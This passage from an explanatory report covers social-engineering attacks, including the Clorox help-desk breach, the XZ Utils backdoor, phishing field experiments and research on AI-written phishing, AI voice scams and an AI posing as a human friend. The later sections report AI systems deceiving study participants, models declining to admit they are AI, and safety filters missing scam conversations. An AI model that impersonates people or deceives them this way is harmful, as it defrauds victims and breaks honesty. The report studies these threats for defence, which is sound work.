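The strongest public evidence is a set of call recordings. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) reports that Clorox's complaint against Cognizant includes three partial transcripts. In one, the caller says "I don't have a password, so I can't connect", and the help-desk agent offers to provide one. But Clorox chose the extracts, and much of the complaint is redacted. Cognizant replies that it was hired for a narrow set of help-desk services, performed them reasonably, and did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity.

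No court has decided who is right. TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach* lists Clorox's four claims as breach of contract, breach of the covenant of good faith, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a California judge dismissed the misrepresentation claim in March 2026 and let most of the case continue. At this stage, a judge asks whether the allegations, if true, would support the claims, so the ruling doesn't establish what happened on the calls.

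The contract gives Clorox a strong reason to portray the agents as reckless. *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, by the law firm Hunton, explains that the 2013 agreement limited damages, with exceptions for gross negligence and certain duties concerning data. Evidence that the caller was unusually convincing would weaken Clorox's case. If the allegations are true, the agent was careless as well as deceived, because handing over a password without any check would have broken the rules even if the caller had been a real employee.

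Even following those rules might not have been enough. A determined impostor can often learn a manager's name, and by the later calls this one allegedly had access to Clorox's own network. The rules for resetting logins were also weak if the identity-checking tool was unavailable.

### The XZ Utils maintainer

The Clorox caller needed an agent's trust for a few minutes, while the attacker in the XZ Utils case spent more than two years earning the trust of one volunteer, Lasse Collin. Collin had for years maintained XZ Utils, a free set of data compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system, largely alone. Mailing lists and code records preserve much of what happened, and the programmer Russ Cox used them to write *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

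In October 2021, an account under the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement. More contributions followed, and Collin accepted them. The next spring, accounts under the names Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens began complaining on the project's mailing lists about slow progress and calling for a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited the time available and that XZ was an "unpaid hobby project". The complaints continued, and by the end of June 2022 Collin was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

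Kumar and Ens left almost no other trace online, which is why many investigators think they were part of the same operation as Jia Tan. Nobody has proved this or publicly established who was behind Jia Tan. Running three accounts in 2022 would not have taken many people, and AI agents have since pressured software maintainers too.

During 2023, the Jia Tan account took over publishing new versions of XZ Utils. In February 2024, the account added files that looked like test data but contained hidden code. An altered script, included in the published package but not in the project's public code repository, inserted that code into the finished software. On some Linux systems, the program that lets administrators log in remotely loads part of XZ Utils. The hidden code created a backdoor in that program, so anyone with the attacker's secret key could run commands on the machine.

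The attacker still had to get the new version into Linux distributions, the packaged systems that people install. Richard Jones, an engineer at Red Hat, later wrote that Jia Tan had spent weeks encouraging him to include it in Fedora, one of the main distributions. Jones had helped fix an error in the new version without knowing that the backdoor was causing it.

Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 while investigating why remote logins on a test machine were about half a second slower than usual. He published a warning on 29 March. The compromised versions had reached several test and early-release systems but very few of the stable ones that most organisations use.

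The attacker built a relationship with Collin to exploit a much more valuable one, between XZ Utils and the distributions that had relied on it for years. Jones had good reason to deal with Jia Tan, who was by then a maintainer of the project. Comparing the name on the release with the project's records would have confirmed Tan's role.

### Would monitoring have caught them?

The people in these cases were each doing something that belonged to their normal role. Help-desk agents reset passwords all day, most people would advise an overworked volunteer to accept help from a reliable contributor, and Jones was fixing a fault in software he helped distribute. The Clorox agent's failure to check identities may have been unusual, but it would not have shown up in a log that recorded only completed resets.

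Monitoring insiders more closely, as is commonly suggested, may not reveal that an employee has been deceived. The Software Engineering Institute recommends establishing a baseline of normal behaviour for networks and employees so that security staff can notice departures from it. That can expose an engineer who suddenly downloads thousands of designs before resigning. But a deceived employee may depart very little from the baseline, because the attacker has chosen someone whose ordinary duties include the action they want.

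Monitoring could still have helped at Clorox if it had followed the accounts instead of the agents. Several resets for one employee in a day, followed by a new phone number, form an odd pattern even when each request looks routine. An automatic alert could have caught it whether the agent was deceived, careless or corrupt. Clorox detected the intrusion within hours, but by then the attacker had an account with privileged access. In the XZ case, Freund noticed a change in the software's behavior without needing to suspect Collin.

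Another proposal is to identify people who are especially easy to deceive. Greitzer and colleagues suggest that personality profiles might do this, but the contradictory findings on openness give employers little guidance. In an earlier paper, they also warn that American law may restrict some psychological tests as mental health testing and may require consent before an employer monitors messages. Even a lawful and accurate test would not have protected XZ Utils, because Collin was a volunteer with no employer to administer it.

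### The people who refused

The Software Engineering Institute acknowledges that case studies are not a valid basis for general conclusions. Such studies can suggest causes for researchers to test but can't show how often an attack succeeds or how much a particular factor raises the risk. Like the fraud records, they leave out most of the people who refused.

The 28 cases don't show whether phishing training works. Many of the organisations had already trained their staff, but if most organisations do so, most victims will have had training even if it prevents many attacks. In one government case, about five employees fell for a false email about staff benefits despite training after an earlier attack. The published account does not include the number of colleagues who received the same email and ignored it, so nobody can calculate a success rate. The effect of fatigue is also hard to judge,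 because a tired employee who refuses a request is unlikely to appear in the news.

The collection's breakdown by industry is no more reliable. Commercial and government organisations had more single-stage cases, but the researchers thought stricter reporting requirements might explain this. Organisations were reluctant to share information about attacks and near misses, even with research institutions. The researchers proposed a confidential database where organisations could report both without punishment, much as hospitals and manufacturers already record near-accidents.

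A few failed attempts have become public anyway. In April 2024, weeks after Freund's warning, the OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used web software, disclosed that it had received a series of similar emails under different names. The senders asked to become maintainers of one of its projects, although they had contributed little to it. The foundation gave none of them access. It isn't known whether they were attackers. Maintainers who turned away similar offers before the XZ case had little reason to tell anyone.

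## Penetration tests and field experiments: how much a familiar name adds

Fraud records mostly leave out refusals. Researchers who send deceptive requests themselves can count them, and can send the same request under different names to measure how much the name matters. Companies run similar tests on their own staff, usually to find weaknesses rather than explain them.

### How companies test their own staff

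In a penetration test, an organisation asks someone to attack its defences so that it can fix them. In a social-engineering test, the testers try to deceive employees by email, by telephone or in person. Bureau Veritas' *What is social engineering and what can you do about it?* describes a professional tester named Jellema, who telephones staff and uses the same tricks as real scammers. Jellema talks to each deceived person straight afterwards, gives a real name and explains that the call was made for their employer.

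The employer authorises the test, and in a large organisation several departments may have to agree. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes a university where a committee of more than eight members, some from legal affairs and human resources, approves each deceptive email before the security team sends it. The university doesn't tell its help desk when a test will run, so the staff there respond as they would to a real attack.

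An employer can authorize tests only on its own people and systems. The furniture maker could hire a tester to send Priya a false invoice, but a test that took over Tom's mailbox would need Marlow Timber's consent too. Fraud through a supplier's hijacked account is therefore one of the hardest kinds to test, even though it is among the most convincing.

Commercial results are hard to compare because testers count different things as success. The university's system records whether each recipient opened the email, clicked the link, replied, entered data or reported the message. In the test that Bethany and colleagues analysed, 11.5% of recipients clicked and 5.1% entered data. A company that published its click rate would look more than twice as vulnerable as one that published its data-entry rate, even if their staff had behaved identically.

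The choice of message matters even more. In the same test, about 1% to 11% of people entered data, depending on which email they received. A company can therefore improve its score from one year to the next just by sending an easier test.

### The same message from a friend and from a stranger

The clearest evidence on relationships comes from an experiment on students at Indiana University in April 2005. In *Social Phishing*, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2005) collected lists of friends from social networking sites and matched them with the university's address book. They sent 487 students forged emails that appeared to come from a friend. Another 94 students received the same email from an invented person with a university address.

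According to Schneier on Security's *Phishing Studies* (2007), the message was "hey, check this out!" and a link. The link led to a site outside the university that asked for the student's university username and password. Jagatic and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the student entered a working password. The university's login system checked the password without storing it.

Of the students who heard from a friend, 349 (72%) gave a working password, compared with 15 (16%) of those who heard from the stranger. The 95% confidence intervals, 68–76% and 9–23%, are far apart, so chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. The text gave no reason to click, so it can't have done much to persuade the students either.

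But "hey, check this out!" is something a friend might well write and a stranger almost never would. A competent attacker posing as a stranger would have invented a better pretext. The 56-percentage-point gap therefore reflects both the friend's name and how well the message suited a friend. Jagatic and colleagues mention an earlier study in which 80% of 400 cadets at the West Point military academy followed a link about their grades sent by a fictitious colonel. That study counted clicks rather than passwords, but it suggests that a stranger with a suitable story can deceive many people. The main advantage of using a friend's name may be that the attacker doesn't need a story.

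The stranger in Indiana wrote from a university address, which the researchers thought might have helped to produce the 16%. If so, a sender with no connection to the university would have done worse, and the gap would have been wider.

After each successful login, the site displayed a message that the server was busy and asked students to try again later. Some kept returning and entering their passwords, even though the browser showed an address unrelated to the university.

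The 72% figure is a poor guide to how people would behave today. The researchers chose students aged 18 to 24 who had published a lot about themselves, because they wanted typical phishing victims rather than typical students. Social networking sites were new at the time, and many participants did not know that anyone could forge a sender's address. Sender checks such as DMARC would now stop many of those forgeries, but they would not stop a message sent from a friend's hijacked account.

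### Complaints from people whose names the researchers used

None of the students had agreed to take part. The university's ethics committee waived the usual requirement for consent because a warning would have changed the result, and the researchers explained the experiment by email afterwards. They also opened a blog for comments, which received 440 posts in three days. Most were supportive, but some commenters called the study unethical or illegal and wanted the researchers fired, expelled or prosecuted. The researchers closed the blog after three days because they couldn't keep up with the abusive posts, some of them from outsiders mocking students who had complained.

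Thirty people, or 1.7% of the 1,731 participants, complained to the campus support centre, and seven asked to leave the study. The participants included 810 people whose addresses the researchers had forged. Some of them heard from puzzled friends, concluded that their computers had a virus and may have changed their passwords needlessly, close to the end of term. An experiment on a relationship always involves a second person, who may be upset even if they were not the target.

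Nobody who posted on the blog admitted giving away a password, and many insisted they never would. The researchers concluded that surveys must badly underestimate how often phishing works.

### Strangers who asked for keys and downloads

Researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands ran a series of experiments in which strangers made requests of employees. The results give a rough idea of how far an attacker can get without any relationship.

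In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues (2015) had 31 people visit 118 employees at their offices and ask for their office keys. Of the employees who had not been warned about such tricks, 62.5% handed them over. Half of the visitors used authority to back up the request, but this had no significant effect. In *Physical location of smart key activators*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues (2018) described another experiment with keys, which they treated as a penetration test of the building. They found that it made no difference how far employees worked from the machines that activate their electronic keys.

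In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues had four students call 48 academic staff. The callers told employees that their computers were sending spam and asked them to download and run a program from an unfamiliar website. If a caller recognised a target, a different caller took over, which kept existing relationships out of the experiment. Of the 26 employees who remembered no warning, 12 (46%) ran the program. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 65%.

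These callers were strangers, but they acted like IT staff, and the employees probably trusted the IT department. The Clorox caller allegedly posed as an employee to the help desk. Both attacks relied on a familiar role, which can work even when nobody recognises the voice.

The email experiment was larger, with 593 employees. In *Spear Phishing in Organisations Explained*, Bullée, Montoya Morales and colleagues (2017) emailed them to ask for personal information and personalised the opening for a random half. Of those who received the general version, 19% gave the information, compared with 29% of those who received the personalised one. The ten-point increase is evidence about tailoring rather than relationships, because a personalised opening shows some knowledge of the recipient but doesn't make the sender someone they know.

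Employees are bad at predicting their own behaviour in these situations. CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, which summarises the Twente research, reports that in a survey of academic researchers in the Netherlands, nobody expected to install software for an unknown caller and only 3% expected to give a stranger their key.

It is surprising that authority had no effect, because so many frauds use a chief executive's name. Other results are mixed. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a field experiment on 2,624 American students in which appeals to authority reduced compliance, while appeals to liking increased it the most. Williams, Hinds and Joinson found the opposite for authority in their workplace study. The effect of a claim to authority may depend on whether the recipient recognises it. A stranger with an impressive title may arouse suspicion, whereas employees are used to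 carrying out their own manager's requests.

### A supervisor's name and GPT-4

Bethany and colleagues included emails posing as messages from an employee's own manager in an early experiment on AI-written phishing. They targeted all 9,129 employees of a large public university, including student workers. GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading language models, and a communications professional each wrote three emails from identical instructions. The researchers lightly edited the professional's versions so that each pair matched in sender, subject, personalisation and urgency.

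The experiment simulated lateral phishing, so the emails bypassed the university's filters and appeared to come from internal addresses. Each employee received one of the six emails, and the table shows the share who entered data on the linked page.

| Apparent sender and subject | Written by the professional | Written by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient's supervisor, about professional development | 164 of 1,541 (10.6%) | 165 of 1,490 (11.1%) |
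| A university office, about glasses for a solar eclipse | 40 of 1,591 (2.5%) | 62 of 1,479 (4.2%) |
| An unknown employee, with a job offer | 18 of 1,520 (1.2%) | 14 of 1,508 (0.9%) |
| All emails | 222 of 4,652 (4.8%) | 241 of 4,477 (5.4%) |

GPT-4 did about as well as the professional overall and significantly better with the eclipse email. Each author wrote only one email on each subject, so the results are more a comparison of six particular messages than of AI and human writers. They show that a model from several years ago could write a phishing email good enough for a large organisation, and that the author mattered much less than the apparent sender and subject.

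Recipients entered data in response to 10.9% of emails from a supervisor, compared with 1.1% of emails from an unknown employee. People opened the supervisor's emails slightly more often, but that explains little of the gap, because 17.6% of those who opened the supervisor's email entered data, compared with 2.1% of those who opened the unknown employee's.

The relationship can't be credited with the whole difference, because the emails also covered different topics. False job offers were the most common phishing attack at this university, so many employees had probably seen one, while a supervisor asking about professional development is routine. To isolate the effect of the supervisor's name, the researchers would have had to send the same request under both names, as Jagatic and colleagues did.

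The researchers also sent a questionnaire to the 463 people who had entered data, but only 34 completed it. On a five-point scale, they rated the influence of the internal address at 4.77 on average and their confidence in the sender's identity at 4.51, compared with 3.43 for the pressure to act quickly. By coincidence, some had discussed professional development with their supervisor earlier that day. An attacker who can read the supervisor's mailbox could arrange the same timing deliberately.

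### Tailored emails since 2024

Later experiments have used more personal details, but mostly without a sender the recipient knows. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) divided 101 participants into four groups, one of which received personalised emails that an AI system had produced without human help. 54% of that group clicked, the same as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% of a control group. With so few people in each group, either the AI or the experts could be considerably more effective despite the equal click rates.

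In a much larger experiment, a human writer still had a higher click rate than an AI system. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) targeted 7,741 staff at TU Braunschweig, a German university. The AI system searched the web for each email address, summarised what it found and wrote a message from an invented outsider, such as someone at an academic conference. About 10% of recipients clicked, compared with about 4% for generic emails. A senior researcher who spent seven minutes on each email got 24 clicks from 99 deliveries.

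That 24% comes from one specialist and a small sample, and the AI system used modest models that an attacker could run privately. Its emails cost about three cents each, so an attacker could make up for a lower success rate by emailing far more people.

How much the tailoring helped depends on the comparison. Czybik and colleagues write that it almost tripled the click rate, while BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind the study, puts the increase at 2.4 times in *AI Goes Phishing*. Both figures compare people who have public profiles with a group of people who mostly don't. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people with public profiles, whose click rates averaged just under 6%. Among comparable employees, tailoring therefore multiplied the click rate by about 1.8. This is still a substantial effect, proportionally similar to the one Bullée and colleagues got from a personalised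 opening.

Recipients with the most public information clicked about half as often as the others, so more information did not make the attack steadily stronger. When profiles were long, the models used slightly less of the detail in the emails, and people with a large public presence may also be more used to unsolicited invitations.

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, came closer to testing a relationship. They asked 180 American workers for details about their jobs, including the name of a coworker and a project they shared, and had GPT-4o write phishing emails using increasing amounts of this information. The participants knew the emails were simulated phishing. They said they would open the link in 47% of messages from a named person who mentioned the coworker, 35% of other messages from a named person and 31% of messages from a department.

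The coworker's name appeared only in emails written with the most information, so the extra detail might explain the higher figure. Of those 358 emails, 300 mentioned the coworker. A rough calculation from the published totals gives the other 58 only about 12 clicks, or 21%. This suggests that the coworker's name mattered more than the extra detail, but GPT-4o decided which emails would mention the coworker, so the two sets may have differed in other ways.

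These emails used the coworker's name as a reference but didn't pretend to come from the coworker, much as an attacker might tell Priya that Dana had already approved the new bank details. Francia and colleagues chose a survey because a field test would have meant sending deceptive messages about real coworkers to real workplaces.

### Why test results may not match real attacks

The online experiments measured clicks, passwords or personal information, but not payments, so a 10% click rate doesn't mean that one employee in ten would send money. In Bethany and colleagues' data, fewer than half of the people who clicked entered anything. There are more chances to stop a false invoice, because it may need a second approval and someone may notice the new account number. At the New York investment firm, the employee authorised a transfer but the operations department stopped it.

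In Verizon's comparison, the median success rate was 40% higher in 35 voice and text campaigns than in email campaigns, but testers can't measure success the same way for every method of contact. A recipient can click a link in a text message, but success on a telephone call has to mean something else, such as giving out a code. Companies may also order telephone tests because they already suspect a weakness, for example at a help desk. The Twente experiments also found higher compliance by telephone (46%) than by email (19% to 29%), but the requests differed too. The evidence is enough to justify testing by telephone, but it doesn't establish how much more dangerous a call is.

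TU Braunschweig's administration and staff council required Czybik and colleagues to brief employees a week before the first email, and the briefing told them to delete anything suspicious. Staff who expect a test may be more careful than usual, so BIFOLD argues that the true effect is probably larger. But the researchers also had their server exempted from the university's spam filter, which might have stopped some of the emails in a real attack. These two conditions change the result in opposite directions, and nobody knows which has the greater effect.

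Tests that impersonate senior people can disrupt the organisation they are meant to protect. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun report in *Phishing in Organizations* that their partner company cancelled a simulated chief-executive fraud because it caused confusion. If other companies react the same way, they will do the least testing for the frauds that cost them the most money.

Enlistment is even harder to test. In a realistic test, the testers would deceive Dana, let Dana forward the request to Priya and then tell them both it was an exercise. The employer could authorise this, but Priya might trust Dana less afterwards, and Dana might reasonably resent having been used.

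Jagatic and colleagues tried something similar with a third email, designed to look like a message that a well-connected friend had forwarded from a group. They expected the extra context to make it more convincing. A programming error sent it to the person who had supposedly written it, with someone else's name in the greeting. Even so, 139 of 260 recipients (53%) gave a working password. Because of the error, the experiment can't show whether a forwarded message is more convincing than a friend's name alone.

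### Does trust pass from the person to the request?

The Indiana experiment supports a strong version of the idea. Trusting a friend's taste gives a student a reason to open a link, but not to type a university password into an unrelated website. Most students entered their passwords anyway, which suggests that their trust in the friend carried over to a request the friend had not mentioned.

Interviews in *Falling for Phishing* (2021) suggest how this happens. All the participants considered whether the sender was legitimate, and they tended to trust email from people they knew without examining the rest of the message. One believed a message was from their partner after looking at the displayed name and an address in the body, both of which an attacker can choose.

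Other evidence shows that people sometimes judge the request separately. In Francia and colleagues' study, 76% of participants' comments about what an email asked them to do gave the request as a reason for suspicion. Requests for passwords or sensitive documents stood out, even in emails with accurate personal details. However, participants knew they were looking at phishing, which probably made them examine requests they would have passed over in a busy inbox.

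A familiar name can also work against the attacker, because the recipient knows how that person normally writes. In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), 17 participants (68%) gave an unfamiliar or inconsistent sender as a reason for suspicion. One doubted a text that used a boss's name because the boss would not have introduced himself that way. This safeguard is weakest when an attacker has taken over the real account and can read old messages to avoid such mistakes.

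The experiments give good evidence that a familiar name makes people more likely to follow a link or enter a password. However, the best experiment is more than twenty years old and involved only students, and the workplace results don't separate the effect of the sender from that of the message's subject. The idea that this trust carries over to large payments rests mainly on fraud cases.

The Indiana design also doesn't work for supplier fraud. A complete stranger has no plausible way to ask Priya to change Marlow's bank details, so there is no natural comparison group for Tom. Researchers could instead send the request to some accounts staff under Tom's name and to others under the name of a new bookkeeper at Marlow. Both groups would trust the company, but only the first would also trust the sender personally.

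## Experiments in which AI poses as a trusted person

In the university phishing tests, AI systems wrote one email to each person and never had to answer a question. AI systems can also call people, respond to their doubts and keep up a conversation for days. Researchers have begun to test how people react to this, and the main experiments so far use recorded scam calls, invented friends and political arguments. No AI system in these experiments posed as someone the participant really knew.

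### A call from a sister in distress

Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues asked 4,100 American adults how they would respond to a scam call (*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, 2026). Each participant heard one recording or read one transcript. The callers were either people or AI voices from six systems, including Google's Gemini and models from OpenAI, ElevenLabs and Sesame. Participants rated the caller on qualities such as trustworthiness and said whether they would do what the caller asked. The researchers also interviewed 12 people about their reasoning.

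The calls used five stories: MasterCard account support, Gmail account support, a donation appeal, a story involving the police and a grandmother, and a sister in distress. Overall, 16.5% of participants said they would comply or were unsure. The sister's call, in a voice cloned with ElevenLabs software, had the highest rate, at 36.1%. Its odds of success (the chance that someone complied divided by the chance that they refused) were 5.3 times those of the MasterCard call, which implies a rate of roughly 10% for MasterCard. The donation and grandmother calls had about three times the odds of the MasterCard call, and the Gmail call did no better than MasterCard.

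The 36.1% includes people who were unsure, and nobody in the study received a real scam call or lost anything, so it doesn't show that a third of people would send money to someone posing as a relative. The researchers used prepared recordings, so participants had to imagine that a stranger's voice was their sister's. The sister's story was also more frightening than the card company's, and she needed help quickly, so the experiment can't show how much of the extra compliance came from the relationship.

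The true rate could be higher, since the Dutch research suggests that people underestimate how readily they would comply with a real caller. But it could also be lower, because people who hear a recording can't ask a question that only their sister could answer, or hang up and ring her.

Human callers also did well with some of these stories, with rates of 32.6% for the donation call and 24.1% for the grandmother call, so the story seems to matter at least as much as whether the caller is a person or a machine. Heiding and colleagues found that compliance depended more on how persuasive the caller seemed than on how human the caller sounded. However, the same participants rated the caller and predicted their own behaviour, and anyone inclined to comply would probably describe the caller as persuasive.

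Participants often mistook AI voices for human ones, but a convincing voice is not always an advantage over text. Several people interviewed by Heiding and colleagues said that vocal cues in the AI calls made them suspicious, while the same words seemed less artificial in writing.

A recording also leaves out the live conversation on which the alleged Manhattan fraud depended, but researchers can test that too. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes an earlier AI calling system that its developers tried on volunteers. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more*, reports on a study in which AI callers debated politics with 4,300 Americans. The callers' apparent gender did not meaningfully affect how persuasive they were.

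Other work shows only that an attack is easy to prepare. *Social Engineering with AI* (2025) used widely available tools to recreate steps of the Arup fraud, with the chief executive of a medium-sized Italian company as the target. The researchers never contacted the executive, so their email and voice tests don't measure how often people comply.

### What a scam call costs

Until recently, a criminal needed a person to make each scam call. Heiding and colleagues argue that AI matters mainly because it removes this cost. A simple formula shows how:

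expected profit per call = (probability of success × average gain) − cost per call

The researchers estimate that a scammer employing callers at American wages would lose $27 per hour of calling. A scammer using the Gemini, Sesame or ElevenLabs voices would instead earn $1 to $3 an hour, while one using any of the other three systems would lose money.

The table gives a worked example of these hourly results, based on six calls an hour, one success per hundred calls and an average gain of $150 per success. Hourly costs are $36 for an American caller and $6 for an AI system. These assumptions are illustrative, but they reproduce the researchers' $27 loss for the American caller and the top of their range for AI.

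| Caller | Expected gain per call | Cost per call | Profit per call | Profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American worker | $1.50 | $6.00 | −$4.50 | −$27.00 |
| American worker, twice as persuasive | $3.00 | $6.00 | −$3.00 | −$18.00 |
| AI system | $1.50 | $1.00 | $0.50 | $3.00 |
| AI system, half as persuasive | $0.75 | $1.00 | −$0.25 | −$1.50 |
| Worker earning $2 an hour | $1.50 | $0.33 | $1.17 | $7.00 |

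Doubling the American worker's success rate would still leave the scammer with a large loss. To break even, the worker would have to convince one person in 25, while the AI system needs to convince only one in 150. An AI caller can be much less persuasive than a person and still be the better investment. Persuasiveness matters more when labour is cheap, because the margins are so small that a modest fall in the success rate turns a profit into a loss.

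Heiding and colleagues also budget $16,120 for building the system, based on 260 hours of an engineer's time at $62 an hour. At their estimated profits, a scammer running one call at a time, day and night, would recover that sum in 226 days with the ElevenLabs system, 282 days with the Gemini system and 655 days with the Sesame system. A scammer who ran a hundred calls at once, with the same profit on each, would recover it in a little over two days with the ElevenLabs system. A person can't make a hundred calls at once, so the advantage of AI grows with the size of the operation.

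The comparison with American wages makes AI look more competitive than it is, because much telephone fraud comes from places where labour is far cheaper. In an online comment, Heiding accepted that a worker in the Philippines earning about $2 an hour would still be more profitable than the AI voices, but expects this to change in the coming years. The last row of the table gives the same result.

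Email is cheaper to automate than speech. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an earlier version of the email experiment by Heiding and colleagues, estimates that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. Heiding says AI already costs less than low-wage workers for this kind of fraud.

Interviews with 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia support the point about wages (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025, *Love, Lies, and Language Models*). Many had been trafficked and forced to spend weeks befriending strangers by text before a senior colleague steered each stranger into a false investment. In one operation with about 300 staff, 87% did this conversational work.

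All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies. None reported that AI had taken over the whole scam, which insiders said was mainly because trafficked labour was still cheaper. Greenberg (2026), in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, adds that some compounds collect ransoms for their workers, which makes replacing them with software even less attractive.

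Business email compromise (BEC) scams, such as false invoices, can be profitable even if few attempts succeed. The average loss in BEC complaints to the FBI in 2025 was $123,000. If a criminal paid someone $36 an hour to spend an eight-hour day on each attempt, one success in about 430 attempts would cover the labour cost of $288 per attempt. Criminals who steal from large companies can afford skilled human impostors, so they gain more from a higher success rate than from cheaper labour. For a theft of $2,000, about one attempt in seven would have to succeed to cover the same labour cost. Cheap AI labour therefore probably changes the risk most for small firms and individuals.

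### A week of messages from an invented friend

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI system could do the compound workers' job. They enrolled 32 volunteers, mostly from a university community, in what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Ten withdrew, leaving 22. Each participant exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. Participants believed both partners were people, but one was an AI system.

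The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. They and the AI partner followed a seven-day plan based on real scam playbooks, though the conversations stayed platonic. The AI partner used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write messages and OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise earlier conversations. Its software added small typing errors, delayed replies by a few minutes and kept it offline overnight. The AI partner could also start a conversation after a long silence.

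At the end of the week, participants answered questionnaires about how much they trusted each partner and how connected they felt. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.78 for the AI system and 3.31 for the human, according to Greenberg, a gap that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.007). The AI system scored significantly higher on emotional trust and connection, but its lead on reliability was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). Priya mostly trusts Tom at Marlow Timber to be reliable, so the strongest results concern a different kind of trust from the one a false invoice exploits.

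On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI system persuaded 46% of the 22 participants (about ten people) and the human 18% (about four), the figures that Ashraf cites. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but give no p-value with it. Because the same people answered both requests, its significance depends on how many complied with both. With these counts, an exact test would pass the usual 5% threshold only if everyone who complied with the human also complied with the AI system.

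The requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the AI system asked participants to try a productivity app that it claimed to have written. Greenberg reports that the researchers varied the request because two identical ones might have made participants suspicious. But trying a friend's own app is a favour, unlike trying a game the friend merely suggests. The researchers could have controlled for this difference by swapping the two requests for half of the participants.

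The human partners may have been weak competition. Greenberg calls the human an expert in romance scams, but the paper describes staff who lacked the months of practice and the desperation of workers in a scam compound. The researchers therefore think real scammers would probably do better.

Participants sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI partner, and one praised it as a very good listener. They may have trusted it largely because it was available and attentive whenever they wrote. A person could do the same for one friend but not for hundreds, so it is hard to separate the AI system's appeal from the ease with which it can give many people this attention.

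The AI partner made mistakes that a real friend would not make. It forgot one participant's name and reintroduced itself to someone it had already met. It blamed a bad memory, and participants accepted this. An invented friend can get away with such slips because nobody knows how that friend normally behaves. If Tom seemed to forget Priya's name in a message after six years, she would have good reason to ring him. Even an impostor with access to Tom's mailbox would not know what the two had said by telephone or in person.

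The models in this experiment date from early 2025, and AI companies have since changed their safeguards. Anthropic told Greenberg that its newer Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance-scam conversations. The researchers replied that this test probably covers the demand for money as well as the friendly messages that come first. In their own tests of newer models, Claude Opus 5 never admitted to being an AI when simply asked, but did when the person said that deceiving people was unethical. Gemini 3.1 Pro admitted it in neither case.

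Automated filters also struggle to detect scams in friendly messages. Gressel and colleagues gave 250 artificial romance-scam conversations to three commercial filters, and none of the filters correctly identified a single one. Yet one of them, Meta's Llama Guard 3, flagged nearly 98% of tax scams, which contain obvious threats. A filter that looks for hostile or plainly criminal language would probably also miss a short note about a supplier's new bank details, since it contains no threats.

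### More persuasive, or only cheaper?

Researchers disagree about whether AI mainly lets criminals contact more people or also makes each conversation more effective. Heiding and colleagues favour the first view for current voice scams, though they do not rule out superhuman persuasion by future systems. The week-long trust study points towards the second view, but a much larger set of experiments on political opinions and charitable giving provides better evidence for it.

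Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about something else, AI systems moved opinion by about 14 points, elite debaters by 8.3 and professional canvassers by 6.9. The AI systems did better even though the debaters included four world champions, had helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

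The researchers also let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI system or a canvasser from a fundraising firm that had worked for the charity. The AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with under 7 pence for the canvassers. Persuading people to give money is closer to fraud than changing their opinions is, but the sums were tiny and the charity was real.

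The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The limits cut the system's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, so an attacker would lose little persuasiveness by making things up.

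An AI system that poses as a particular person has to give up much of this advantage. Tom would not send Priya 300 words of argument within a second of her question, so a message like that would expose the impostor. In the experiment, slowing the AI system down made it seem more human but less persuasive. An AI system could keep the advantage where people expect long, instant answers, for example from a bank's customer-service chatbot. When it poses as a bookkeeper or a boss, imitating that person more accurately would probably make it less persuasive.

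The week-long trust study is some evidence against this. The AI partner wrote short messages and waited before replying, yet participants still trusted it more than the human. A week of attention may have made up for the lack of long arguments. But the study involved only 22 people, and the human partners had little practice, so it is much weaker evidence than the comparison with the debaters.

The trust study and the debates also suggest that scale and persuasive power are partly linked. An AI system can give every target more attention and more words than a human scammer has time to give, and both seem to make people more likely to agree. Cheaper labour can therefore raise the success rate even if the scammer's skill stays the same.

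### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

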